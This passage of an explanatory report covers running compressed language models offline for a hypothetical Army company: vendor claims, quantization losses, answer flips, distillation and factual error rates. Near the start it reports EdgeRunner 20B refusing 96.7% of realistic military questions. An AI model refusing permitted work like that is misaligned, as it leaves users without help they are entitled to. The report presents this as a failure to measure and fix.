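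A model can also fail by refusing legitimate military questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports that EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of 221 questions that Army veterans chose as realistic but likely to trigger a refusal.

In EdgeRunner AI's marketing, the title *EdgeRunner Achieves GPT 5 Level Performance For Key Military Tasks* leaves out the exceptions. A summary printed beside *EdgeRunner Releases WarClaw for Agentic Decision Dominance at the Tactical Edge* extends the claim of GPT-5-level performance to all "four military test sets", including the medic set.

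### EdgeRunner-Camo

In August 2026 EdgeRunner AI announced EdgeRunner-Camo, a model it built with the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center. The company's release, *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army Artificial Intelligence Integration Center Collaborate*, claims that the model cut errors by up to 37% on six new Army tests. That figure is the best of the six results, and the release doesn't name the model that EdgeRunner-Camo was built from or compared with. A 37% cut could take an error rate from 40% to 25%, or from 10% to about 6%. The release refers readers to a separate report for the methods and the result of each test.

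The training data sound more realistic than EdgeRunner 20B's. 商傳媒's *美國陸軍聯手 EdgeRunner AI 軍用 AI 模型錯誤率驟降近四成* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of a Defense Post article, reports that the partners drew on 1.4 million conversations with CamoGPT. The summary describes CamoGPT as an older EdgeRunner model, but DefenseScoop (2026) reports that the Army centre began prototyping it in 2024 and that thousands of people use it daily. The conversations should reflect what Army staff actually ask. But the partners removed questions that needed outside tools or retrieval, so the training is less relevant to finding a step in a manual.

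Aidan Doyle, an engineer at the Army centre, said in the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* that an Army-specific model would be much better at recognising Army acronyms and giving advice based on doctrine. This improvement is plausible and would help with summaries full of abbreviations, but it was Doyle's expectation rather than a test result.

### Tests from outside the company

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* warns that the Pentagon lacks standard, comprehensive AI safety benchmarks and so risks buying models that underperform. Researchers outside the companies have begun to write some. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turns the law of war, the rules of engagement and the Pentagon's ethics regulation into multiple-choice questions. Such a test can identify rules that a model gets wrong, but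 a right answer is weaker evidence that the model would apply the rule to a confusing report at night.

Conversation can reveal differences between models that fixed questions miss. In Boyce (2026), three faculty panels at the US Army War College gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok an oral examination. All four passed without the core course materials, but one did significantly better than the others, a difference that general benchmarks had not shown. The panels didn't examine a local model. A similar examination of EdgeRunner 20B would show whether it can handle follow-up questions, which its four test sets don't include.

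### When "85% as capable" is good enough

Sherman Williams, an investor, said that a reachable model "85% as capable" beats an unreachable GPT-5. He also conceded to Defense One that no start-up would beat the big models on measures such as reasoning benchmarks. He argues, correctly, that context matters more, but context also determines whether the weaker model is worth using at all.

If "85% as capable" means 85% as many right answers, the local model gets about 81 of 100 questions right when the frontier model gets 95. The local model makes about 19 errors and the frontier model makes 5, so the local model makes nearly four times as many.

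Whether those 19 errors matter depends on what they cost and how many the staff catch. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right, *V* the value of a right answer, *C* the cost of an unnoticed wrong one, and *d* the share of wrong answers that the user catches. Ignoring the time spent on checks, the model is better than having no answer at all when

*aV* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)*C*.

If *a* is 0.81 and nobody checks the answers, the model is worth using only when an unnoticed error does less than about 4 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If the user catches nine errors in ten, that limit rises to about 43 times. A quick check can therefore improve a weak model's usefulness more than a modest gain in accuracy would. The model has to meet a stricter standard where the unit has another method, such as the dose card.

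Williams's argument holds best for finding a maintenance step in a stored manual, because the mechanic reads the figure from the page and will notice most wrong results. It holds for summaries if an officer can trace each line to a report and no decision depends on the summary alone. It also holds for a first sort of captured notes, since even a poor translation is enough to tell a shopping list from a page of grid references. It fails for drug doses, because the medic can't catch errors and any error may kill the patient. It also fails for deciding to fire on a suspicious vehicle, though it holds for pointing a camera at one.

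Some tasks may be beyond both models. Andrew Markoff, who co-founded the military AI start-up Smack Technologies, told Defense One that commercial language models can't do the detailed time and distance calculations needed to coordinate a large strike. He sells an alternative, so his claim needs independent support. But if he is right, a local model 85% as capable at that task is useless for it too. He also said that the expertise such a system needs isn't in doctrinal manuals, which would limit what any model can learn from military documents.

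The argument also depends on the larger model being unavailable for as long as the answer matters. If a captured note can wait for the invented company's daily hours of connection, the company can use the local model to decide which notes to send first and leave the careful translation to a linguist or a frontier model.

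## Shrinking the model and measuring what is lost

The invented company's laptop can hold its 20-billion-parameter model only at 4 bits per weight, because even at 8 bits the weights would take up 20 GB. Test scores from the 16-bit original don't necessarily apply to this rounded copy.

In practice the copy takes up more than the 10 GB that 4 bits per weight would give, because a 4-bit file has to store scaling factors as well as weights. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) compares formats for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. One common format uses about 4.5 bits per weight, which would make the company's file 11.25 GB.

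The model also needs working memory, mostly for its key-value (KV) cache, which holds intermediate results for every token it has read or written. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, needs 2.75 GB of cache for 18,000 tokens. Thirty patrol reports of 450 words each are about that long. If the company's model needs a similar cache, summarising the reports takes 14 GB and leaves 2 GB for the operating system and the maps.

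### How rounding works

Quantization replaces each weight with a small whole number and stores a scale, *s*, that turns the whole numbers back into approximate weights. In the simplest method, which Marchisio, Dash and colleagues (2024) set out in *How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?*, the scale depends on the largest weight and on the number of bits, *b*:

*s* = max|*w*| / (2^(*b*−1) − 1)

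The software divides each weight by *s* and rounds the result to the nearest whole number. When the model runs, it multiplies that number by *s*. At 4 bits, the formula for *s* divides by 7, so the stored numbers run from −7 to 7. For example, if the largest weight in an invented group of four is 1.40, the scale *s* is 1.40 / 7 = 0.2.

| Original weight | Divided by 0.2 | Stored number | Restored at 4 bits | Restored at 8 bits |
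|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |
| −0.05 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | −0.055 |
| 0.11 | 0.55 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.110 |
| 1.40 | 7 | 7 | 1.4 | 1.400 |

At 4 bits, the large weight makes the scale so coarse that two of the three small weights round to zero and the third, 0.11, nearly doubles. At 8 bits the formula divides by 127, and all four weights are almost unchanged after rounding. At 3 bits it divides by 3, and 0.11 also rounds to zero. Each bit removed roughly doubles the gap between the available values, which by Kurt's approximation makes the variance of the rounding error about four times as large.

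Smaller weights also make the model faster, because the processor fetches less from memory for each token. Kim and colleagues point out that quantizing only the weights does not change the amount of arithmetic.

### Limiting the damage

The most direct remedy is to give each small group of weights its own scale. If 1.40 falls into a different group, the other three weights get a scale of about 0.016 and come back as 0.016, −0.047 and 0.11. A 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit of storage per weight, and one for every 128 adds an eighth of a bit. Marchisio and colleagues compared one scale per column of weights with one per group at 4 bits on Command R+, a model with 103 billion parameters. On maths problems in languages other than English, the model lost 8.8% of its score with a scale per column and 2.9% with a scale per group.

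GPTQ, a widely used method, runs sample text (calibration data) through the model to find which rounding errors change a layer's output most. It then adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for errors in the ones it has rounded. For example, if it has rounded one weight up, it can lower another whose input tends to rise and fall with the first weight's input.

AWQ, its main alternative, uses calibration data to find the weights that multiply large inputs, where rounding errors do the most harm. It enlarges these weights before rounding and shrinks their inputs by the same factor. In the example, doubling 0.11 gives 0.22, which rounds to 0.2. Because the input is halved, the weight acts like 0.1, and the error falls from 0.09 to 0.01.

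GPTQ and AWQ compress a model after it has been trained. Quantization-aware training (QAT) includes the rounding in the training, so the model can adapt to it, but this takes far more data and computing power. *ThinkBit* (2026) combines QAT with other steps to compress Qwen3 models to 2 bits. On MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, its 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.2, against 35.2 for the smallest 2-bit file already published. At 14 billion parameters, the gap was much narrower, 94.8 against 85.2. Training on complete examples of reasoning made more difference than any other step.

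Pruning removes weights individually or as whole rows, columns or layers. Removing individual weights leaves scattered zeros, which save memory only if the file format and the processor can skip them, whereas removing a layer always makes the model smaller. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) removed the last layers of Llama2-13b one by one. The model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test hardly changed at first, but more of its answers differed from the original model's with each layer removed.

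### Losses at 8, 4, 3 and 2 bits

Kurtić, Marques and colleagues (2024) ran more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models for *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (BF16 is a 16-bit number format). They found an 8-bit floating-point format essentially lossless. Four-bit weights also seemed to lose little. With them, the smallest model, which has 8 billion parameters, fell from 74.1 to 73.1 on an easier group of tests, from 27.6 to 26.5 on a harder one, and from 67.3 to 67.1 on writing short programs.

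Rounding errors have more chances to build up in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested a family of these models on maths, science and programming. The table shows average scores on five tests, using the better of GPTQ and AWQ in each case.

| Parameters | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
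| 1.5 billion | 48.7 | 47.4 | 38.1 |
| 7 billion | 63.3 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 32 billion | 74.5 | 73.7 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues describe 4-bit weights as near-lossless, meaning a drop of no more than 1%. Two of the four models lost slightly more than a point, and the 7-billion-parameter model's small gain is probably due to chance. The drop at 3 bits is much clearer, especially for the smallest model.

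Shrinking a model reduces its accuracy more on hard problems than on easy ones. When the researchers stored the 32-billion-parameter model's weights, cache and intermediate values all at 4 bits, it lost 4.2 points on competition maths and nothing on school arithmetic. The supply sergeant's fuel estimate is closer to school arithmetic, so a good 4-bit model may handle it about as well as the original. At 3 bits, accuracy can fall even on school arithmetic. Kurt found that Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters fell from 77.6% to 68.3% on it in the smallest 3-bit format. The largest 3-bit format, whose file is only slightly bigger, scored 74.1%.

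Below 3 bits, a model's average score can be misleading. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) tested two methods of compressing Qwen3-8B to 2 bits. The model's average on question-answering tests fell from 71.0 to 60.8 with one method and 63.7 with the other, while its score for writing programs fell from 64.0 to 2.4 and 7.9, respectively. This is probably because many of the questions only require the model to pick an option, while a single wrong token can break a program. Filling in a maintenance form with exact part numbers may be more like writing a program than answering those questions.

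Malik, Devan and Mehra (2026) restricted each weight to three possible values, or about 1.58 bits, in a company report titled *Post-Training Ternarization of Qwen3-4B*. Their 4-billion-parameter model's average test score fell from 64.5% to 54.7%, with the largest losses on tests that depend on stored knowledge. They had not yet shown any gain in speed.

Using very few bits can also waste time and battery power. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares 16-bit and 2-bit models with output limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. Higher limits made the 16-bit model more accurate, but the 2-bit model wrote more without becoming more accurate. A test with a short limit would have missed this because it would have cut the model off early.

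### Long inputs and other languages

Most of these tests use short questions in English, but the company wants to summarise 30 reports and translate captured notes. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tests five Llama and Qwen models, mostly on inputs of 64,000 to 128,000 tokens. Several tasks required the model to find an item planted in a long text, as an officer might look for one warning in a pile of reports.

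The 8-bit versions lost less than one point on average. At 4 bits, the average loss was 1.8 points with AWQ, 2.7 with GPTQ and 6.9 with a format called BNB-nf4. In the worst case, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 lost 59 points on a multilingual search task with BNB-nf4, while the similarly sized Qwen 2.5 gained 0.6 points with the same format. BNB-nf4 is the default 4-bit option in some popular software, so a developer in a hurry could easily end up using it.

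The company's laptop couldn't hold such long inputs anyway, because 64,000 tokens would need nearly 10 GB of cache at Qwen3-14B's rate. Losses in the study grew with input length, so an input of 18,000 tokens should be safer, though not necessarily as safe as a one-line question.

Developers can free some memory by quantizing the cache too. In tests by Liu and colleagues, the best method for a 4-bit cache barely lowered the scores of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The choice of method was critical for the 7-billion-parameter model. One method lowered its average score by 1.7 points, but another cut it from 63.3 to 6.3 because a few extreme values in that model's cache made the rounding inaccurate.

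Quantization often lowers scores more in other languages than in English. Marchisio and colleagues found that Command R, which has 35 billion parameters, lost 13.1% of its maths score at 4 bits in five other languages and 2.2% in English. Mekala's team saw a similar gap in long searches, where BNB-nf4 lowered scores by 14 points in widely used languages other than English and by at most 4.6 points in English. *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports no such gap for Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. It covers only one model, in llama.cpp's formats, so it is better evidence that the gap can be avoided than that it is rare.

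For the captured notes, the translation scores are more relevant than the maths scores. Command R's score for translating into English fell by only 0.7% at 4 bits. But that score measures how closely the wording matches a reference translation, so it would hardly change if the model dropped the "not" from "this track is not mined".

Human judges can notice losses that don't show up in automatic scores. Marchisio and colleagues report that Command R+ at 4 bits lost 1.7% in Japanese on automatic tests but 16.0% according to human evaluators. These percentages measure different things, because the evaluators compared pairs of answers. A 16% loss means they preferred the quantized model's answer 42% of the time instead of 50%. With 150 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, so the Japanese result could, just barely, be due to chance. The average over four languages, about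 45%, is more reliable. This is good evidence that people noticed a difference on hard prompts, but it doesn't show that the damage was nine times as great as the automatic tests indicated.

### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what to test. Mekala's team used the same GPTQ file of Llama 3.1 as Kurtić's team but was more pessimistic about 4-bit models. Kurtić's team averaged its long-text results over lengths from 4,000 tokens up, so easy short inputs made the hard long ones count for less. It also tested only Llama models, and GPTQ was the only 4-bit method it used on long texts.

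The loss also depends on how carefully the model is prepared. An earlier study reported that Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters lost 10 points when its weights and intermediate values were both 8-bit integers. Kurtić and colleagues reduced the loss to 0.7 points by tuning the procedure. After choosing better calibration data and a better way of setting the scales, they also found that the 8-billion-parameter model scored clearly higher at programming with GPTQ than with AWQ (67.1 against 63.0). Liu's team recommends AWQ for reasoning models, partly because it is quicker to apply and less sensitive to the calibration data.

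Some of the gap comes from how teams calculate the loss. Command R's maths score fell from 49.8 to 43.3, which was reported as a relative loss of 13.1% but which another team would report as 6.5 points.

So knowing that a model is 4-bit is not enough to predict how it will perform. The company would also need to know the quantization method, the calibration data and the cache format, and it should ask for results from the exact model file it will carry.

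### Answers that change while accuracy stays the same

Suppose quantizing a model turns 40 of its 1,000 test answers from right to wrong and another 40 from wrong to right. Its accuracy is unchanged, even though 8% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues call these changes flips. They don't count changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those would add 20–40% to the number of flips on multiple-choice tests.

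In the main comparison of six quantization schemes, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Larger models and easier questions had fewer flips. On multi-step school arithmetic, 12–30% of answers flipped with one popular family of 8-bit and 4-bit formats.

Gains and losses can balance, even though a changed wrong answer may still be wrong, because shrinking a model tends to change a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones. A little rounding noise can swap the model's two most probable options when the margin, the gap in probability between them, is small, and margins tend to be smaller when the model is wrong. With 4-bit GPTQ, Llama2-13b changed 6.1% of its right answers on a general-knowledge test and 14.4% of its wrong ones. If it had started with 530 right answers out of 1,000 (an invented figure), about 32 right answers would have become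 wrong and about 68 wrong ones would have changed. Accuracy would stay level if just under half of those 68 became right.

*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) turns this into a formula for reward models, which score other models' answers. If *m* is the margin and *σ* is the typical size of the rounding noise, then

P(flip) = Φ(−|*m*| / *σ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A tied decision flips half the time, one with a margin of *σ* flips about 16% of the time, and one with a margin of 2*σ* about 2% of the time. The formula works less well for models that give their verdict as text, but the same balancing occurs there. When Qwen2.5-7B acted as a judge, simple 4-bit rounding changed 6.37% of its decisions, 94 for the worse and 96 for the better. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B, which had far more near-ties, changed 37.6%. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language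 Models* (2026) likewise traces the number of flips to how many decisions were nearly tied.

Some flips occur even without compression. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which studies small decision-making models, reruns the uncompressed model with its inputs grouped and ordered differently to count these flips. Researchers who skip this step may mistake ordinary variation for an effect of quantization.

Flips don't in themselves harm a company that has never used the 16-bit model, because it gets the same number of wrong answers either way. They matter if someone relies on earlier results. Suppose the staff tried 1,000 questions on the 16-bit model in barracks and listed the ones it got right. In the example above, that list would be wrong about 80 of the questions once they switched to the laptop. Flips also matter when the new errors are more serious than the old ones, such as when the model now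 gets ranks right but fuel capacities wrong. Research reviewed in *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) found that 4-bit GPTQ can also change how confident a model is, so the staff can't rely on its confidence to spot the new errors.

### Rare cases in images

Averages can also hide damage to rare cases. Marchisio and colleagues cite 2019 and 2020 papers on image classifiers by Sara Hooker and others, which found that pruning and quantization disproportionately harm features that seldom appear in the training data.

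A drone's vehicle detector could suffer in the same way. In a test with 1,000 pictures of vehicles, 20 might show vehicles under camouflage netting. Suppose the original model recognises 15 of those 20 and the compressed one only 9. If nothing else changes, overall accuracy falls by 0.6 percentage points, but the detector now misses more than half of the netted vehicles, which may be the ones the company most needs to find.

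In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about pictures. They found that 4-bit quantization barely changed accuracy and flipped only 265 of 9,000 answers, or about 3%. But it could also shift the scores behind the yes-or-no answers towards those the model gave when the researchers replaced the picture with averaged image data. In those cases the picture had less influence on the result, even where the answer stayed the same. That would be worrying in a model that has to say whether there is a vehicle under a net. These models are different from the compact detectors on most drones, though, so the result is a reason to test detectors on rare cases rather than evidence that they fail.

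### More weights or more bits

The company could also use the same memory for a model with half as many weights and twice as many bits per weight. Kim and colleagues compared such choices across about 1,700 combinations of Qwen3 models and settings. The table uses their memory figures.

| Model | Weights | Cache for 18,000 tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B at 4 bits | 5.7 GB | 2.5 GB | 8.2 GB |
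| Qwen3-8B at 8 bits | 8.9 GB | 2.5 GB | 11.4 GB |
| Qwen3-14B at 4 bits | 9.3 GB | 2.8 GB | 12.1 GB |
| Qwen3-14B at 8 bits | 15.5 GB | 2.8 GB | 18.3 GB |

On competition maths, the 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits consistently beat the 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, although it needs slightly less memory. On graduate-level science questions, 4-bit models generally made the best use of memory. The researchers suggest that calculation depends on precise weights, while stored knowledge depends on having many of them. This is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

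Liu and colleagues got a different result for programming. Two 32-billion-parameter models at 3 bits, with files of about 14.5 GB, beat a 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits, with a file of about the same size, by around 17 points. However, storing a small model at 16 bits is wasteful, since 8 bits would have been nearly as accurate in half the space. The 32-billion model at 3 bits also averaged only one point more than the 14-billion model at 4 bits, though its file was roughly 5 GB larger.

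A larger model at 2 bits can do worse than a smaller one at 8 bits. Even after the special training in *ThinkBit*, the 2-bit Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 73.0 on MATH-500, while an 8-bit model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 76.0.

For the company, the 20-billion-parameter model at 4 bits is a reasonable starting point, with a 10-billion-parameter model at 8 bits as the alternative. The larger model's main advantage is probably the knowledge it holds, which matters less if the company only gives it tasks that include the necessary information. The smaller model may be better at long calculations. Both need about 11 GB for their weights, so the company can test them on the same patrol reports and fuel problems before it leaves barracks. If neither leaves enough memory for the maps, a smaller model at 4 bits is probably safer than the 20-billion-parameter model at 2 bits.

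## Gaps in the knowledge of small and distilled models

Unlike quantization, distillation produces a new model, the student, by training it to copy a larger one, the teacher. A local model may be both distilled and quantized. Distillation can make a small model much better at working through a problem, but it transfers far less factual knowledge, such as the torque figures a mechanic might ask for.

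### What the student copies

In the classic method, the student copies the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a large vehicle detector looks at a drone image and gives raw scores of 6 for a tank, 4 for an armoured personnel carrier and 1 for a tractor (invented figures). The softmax function turns each score *vᵢ* into a probability:

*pᵢ* = exp(*vᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*vⱼ*/*T*)

*T* is called the temperature. At the usual setting of 1, the probabilities are about 88%, 12% and 0.6%. At 4 they are 53%, 32% and 15%, so the student gets a stronger signal that this tank looks more like a personnel carrier than a tractor.

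Training then tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

*L* = −*α* log *q*(correct) + (1 − *α*) *T*² Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*)

The first term penalises the student for giving the correct answer a low probability at temperature 1. The second measures how far the student's probabilities *qᵢ* are from the teacher's *pᵢ* when both use the higher temperature, and *α* sets the balance between the terms. *KDExplainer* (2021) gives the loss without the *T*². *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) recommends that factor because the second term would otherwise have less influence as the temperature rises. In a language model the possible answers are tokens, and training compares the two models' probabilities at every token.

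Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A small network made 146 errors when trained on its own and 74 when also trained to match a large network's probabilities. The large network made 67. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. The large network's probabilities for images of other digits evidently showed how much each one looked like a 3.

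A developer can also train the student on text that the teacher writes. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), the teacher translates the training sentences, and the student learns from those translations as if they were correct. The translations don't show which other words the teacher rated as likely. Training on the teacher's text is often the only option when the teacher runs on an online service that returns only text. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used written answers from its large reasoning model R1 to make its R1-Distill models. According to *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter version learned from 800,000 selected examples.

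### Why facts transfer less well

A habit such as checking the units before multiplying can appear in thousands of the teacher's answers, and the student can apply it to new questions. The torque for a particular wheel nut appears only in answers that happen to mention it, and the student can't infer it from the torques of other nuts the way it could infer what a 3 looks like from the other digits.

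In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a broad range of requests. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the training did not improve the models' scores on Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident, orderly style, and raters without expert knowledge missed the errors. Staff at a disconnected command post could easily miss such errors too.

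Narrow training worked much better. About 6,000 ChatGPT-written examples in the style of Natural Questions brought the students close to ChatGPT's score on that test. The examples were too few to contain most of the facts tested, so they probably helped the models produce facts they had already stored. Such training is useful for a model with one job, but it wouldn't supply a torque figure missing from the model's training data.

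Reasoning models show a similar split. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared student models before and after distillation. The table gives the percentage of questions they answered correctly on SimpleQA (4,326 difficult factual questions) and TriviaQA (easier quiz questions). The models had no documents to consult.

| Starting model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
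|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

The smallest model lost 16 points on TriviaQA, but *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) reports that the distilled version solves about a third of the problems in AIME 2025, a difficult school mathematics competition. A developer who tested it only on mathematics would miss the loss on TriviaQA.

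Yao and colleagues report only accuracy, so their figures don't show whether the student models gave more false answers or just declined more often. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) counts false answers and reports far more of them on three tests after training on long reasoning examples. Reasoning itself may not be the cause, because in Yao's tests, models given reinforcement learning (practice on problems with checkable answers) after learning from such examples became slightly more accurate on facts, including one with 9 billion parameters.

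It is also unclear how much of the teacher's reasoning the student acquires. *ReJump* (2025) reports that students adopt their teachers' habits of exploring and verifying. But *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) describes a distilled 32-billion-parameter model that writes "Wait..." as if to reconsider, then keeps its first guess. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) measured the correlation between how much models write on a problem and how long people take to solve it. It was 0.64 for the teacher, 0.34 for its students and 0.53 for the students before distillation. Students seem to copy the visible steps of reasoning more reliably than they learn when a problem needs them.

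Outsiders can't fully inspect the earlier training of the models in any of these comparisons. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, avoids that problem by using artificial facts. Each fact is a random lookup table, so a student can't deduce a missing entry, and the researchers can vary the skill of combining facts separately from the facts themselves.

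EdgeRunner 20B's training records came from documents, so its military facts didn't have to come from a teacher model's memory. FitzGerald and colleagues also tried adding reasoning written by the larger gpt-oss-120b, and every run with it did worse than the same run without it. They suggest that simple question-and-answer records work best for adding knowledge.

### How many facts fit

Even with perfect training material, a small model can store only a limited amount of knowledge. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this limit by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, a university, an employer and three other attributes, nearly all chosen at random. A date with 67,200 possibilities takes about 16 bits to specify, and a university from a list of 300 takes about 8. The researchers used a model's accuracy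 in reproducing these details to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

After enough training, the models Allen-Zhu and Li tested stored about 2 bits of fact per parameter. A 3-billion-parameter model could therefore hold 6 billion bits, or about 750 MB, measured as compressed facts rather than text. They estimate that 14 billion bits, the limit for a 7-billion-parameter model, would exceed the contents of English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

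Real models store much less than their capacity allows. Models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact, in varied wording, to store 2 bits per parameter, and with 100 exposures they stored only 1 bit. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, models with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. Labelling the useful text with its source reduced that loss to a factor of two. FitzGerald and colleagues recommend 5 to 10 passes through their records, so EdgeRunner 20B would be exposed at most ten times to a fact that appears in only one record. A model with spare capacity may need fewer exposures than a nearly full one, but it is still unlikely to memorise an obscure maintenance figure.

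Rounding the weights to 8 bits did no measurable harm, but rounding them to 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. By these figures, the invented company's 20-billion-parameter model would hold at most 1.75 GB of facts at 4 bits, while the 10-billion-parameter alternative would hold 2.5 GB at 8 bits. This casts some doubt on whether the larger model would know more. However, the 4-bit figure comes from one method of rounding, and a model that isn't filled to capacity may lose less.

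The synthetic biographies let researchers count facts exactly and rule out lucky inference, but they can't show which facts a commercial model has stored or how often it will answer a mechanic correctly. The figure of 2 bits per parameter also depends on the experiment. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured about 3.6 bits per parameter with random data, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reported about 0.8 in a similar test with random labels. The finding that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters is more dependable.

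Results from real models are consistent with this. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models on about 1,300 factual questions, from well known to very obscure. Scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. On that trend, halving a model from 20 to 10 billion parameters would lower its score by about 5 points, so the larger model does better here, but the company would have to test both. Newer models scored no better than older ones of the same size, although scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. Li removed questions that a smaller reference model got right and a larger one got wrong, which makes the relation between size and score look more regular than it is. But published SimpleQA scores for ten models show the same pattern.

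Li also found that models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years and to fewer than 1% of those about capitals. Any plausible four-digit number can pass for a year. Models probably make the same kind of error with torque settings and part numbers. A model may also store plenty about a famous object without its dates, because most texts that name a bridge, for example, don't say when it opened. Similarly, a model may describe a truck fluently but give the wrong torque for its wheel nuts.

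### Right, wrong and unanswered

EdgeRunner AI built EdgeRunner 20B from gpt-oss-20b, so the two models likely share weaknesses. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports right and wrong answers separately for SimpleQA and PersonQA, a set of questions about people. *S³* (2026) adds results for a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. None of the models could look anything up. In the table, "no answer" is the remaining share of questions.

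| Test and model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, gpt-oss-20b | 6.7% | 91.4% | 1.9% |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.1% | 78.2% | 2.7% |
| SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b | 16.8% | 78.2% | 5.0% |
| SimpleQA, o4-mini | 23.4% | 75.0% | 1.6% |
| PersonQA, gpt-oss-20b | 15.5% | 53.2% | 31.3% |
| PersonQA, gpt-oss-120b | 29.8% | 49.1% | 21.1% |
| PersonQA, o4-mini | 35.6% | 36.1% | 28.3% |

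The smaller gpt-oss model, which fits on a laptop, gave a false answer to more than nine in ten SimpleQA questions and hardly ever declined to answer. SimpleQA uses questions that GPT-4 had answered incorrectly, so this isn't the error rate for everyday questions, and EdgeRunner 20B's military training may have improved its answers to military ones. On AIME 2025, a competition maths test, the smaller gpt-oss model scored 91.7% at the highest reasoning setting, almost as high as the larger model's 92.5%. Yet it answered fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions correctly. It also scored 42.5 against the larger model's 57.6 on HealthBench, a test built from health conversations, and that gap matters more to the medic than the similar maths scores.

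The Qwen3 figure is somewhat uncertain because Yao and colleagues measured only 6.7% for Qwen3-32B, a model of similar size from the same family. Differences in the model version, prompts or marking may account for much of the gap between the two figures.

"Hallucination rate" is also defined in more than one way. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, while *S³* divides them by the questions the model answered. On PersonQA, gpt-oss-20b has a rate of 53% by OpenAI's definition and 77% by the one in *S³*.

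Letting the model reason for longer doesn't supply missing facts. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, told gpt-oss-20b to answer only when sure. As its reasoning effort rose from low to high, wrong answers on SimpleQA increased by 25 percentage points without a consistent gain in right ones. In 95% of the new errors, the model had declined to answer at the lower setting. In one case, its reasoning went from "maybe in 2005" to near-certainty and included invented supporting details. This may help explain why EdgeRunner 20B's measured errors on the combat-medic set rose with reasoning effort. Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical argument that extra computation on a fixed model can't add information about the right answer, so a missing fact has to come from outside the model.

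### One question about a wheel nut

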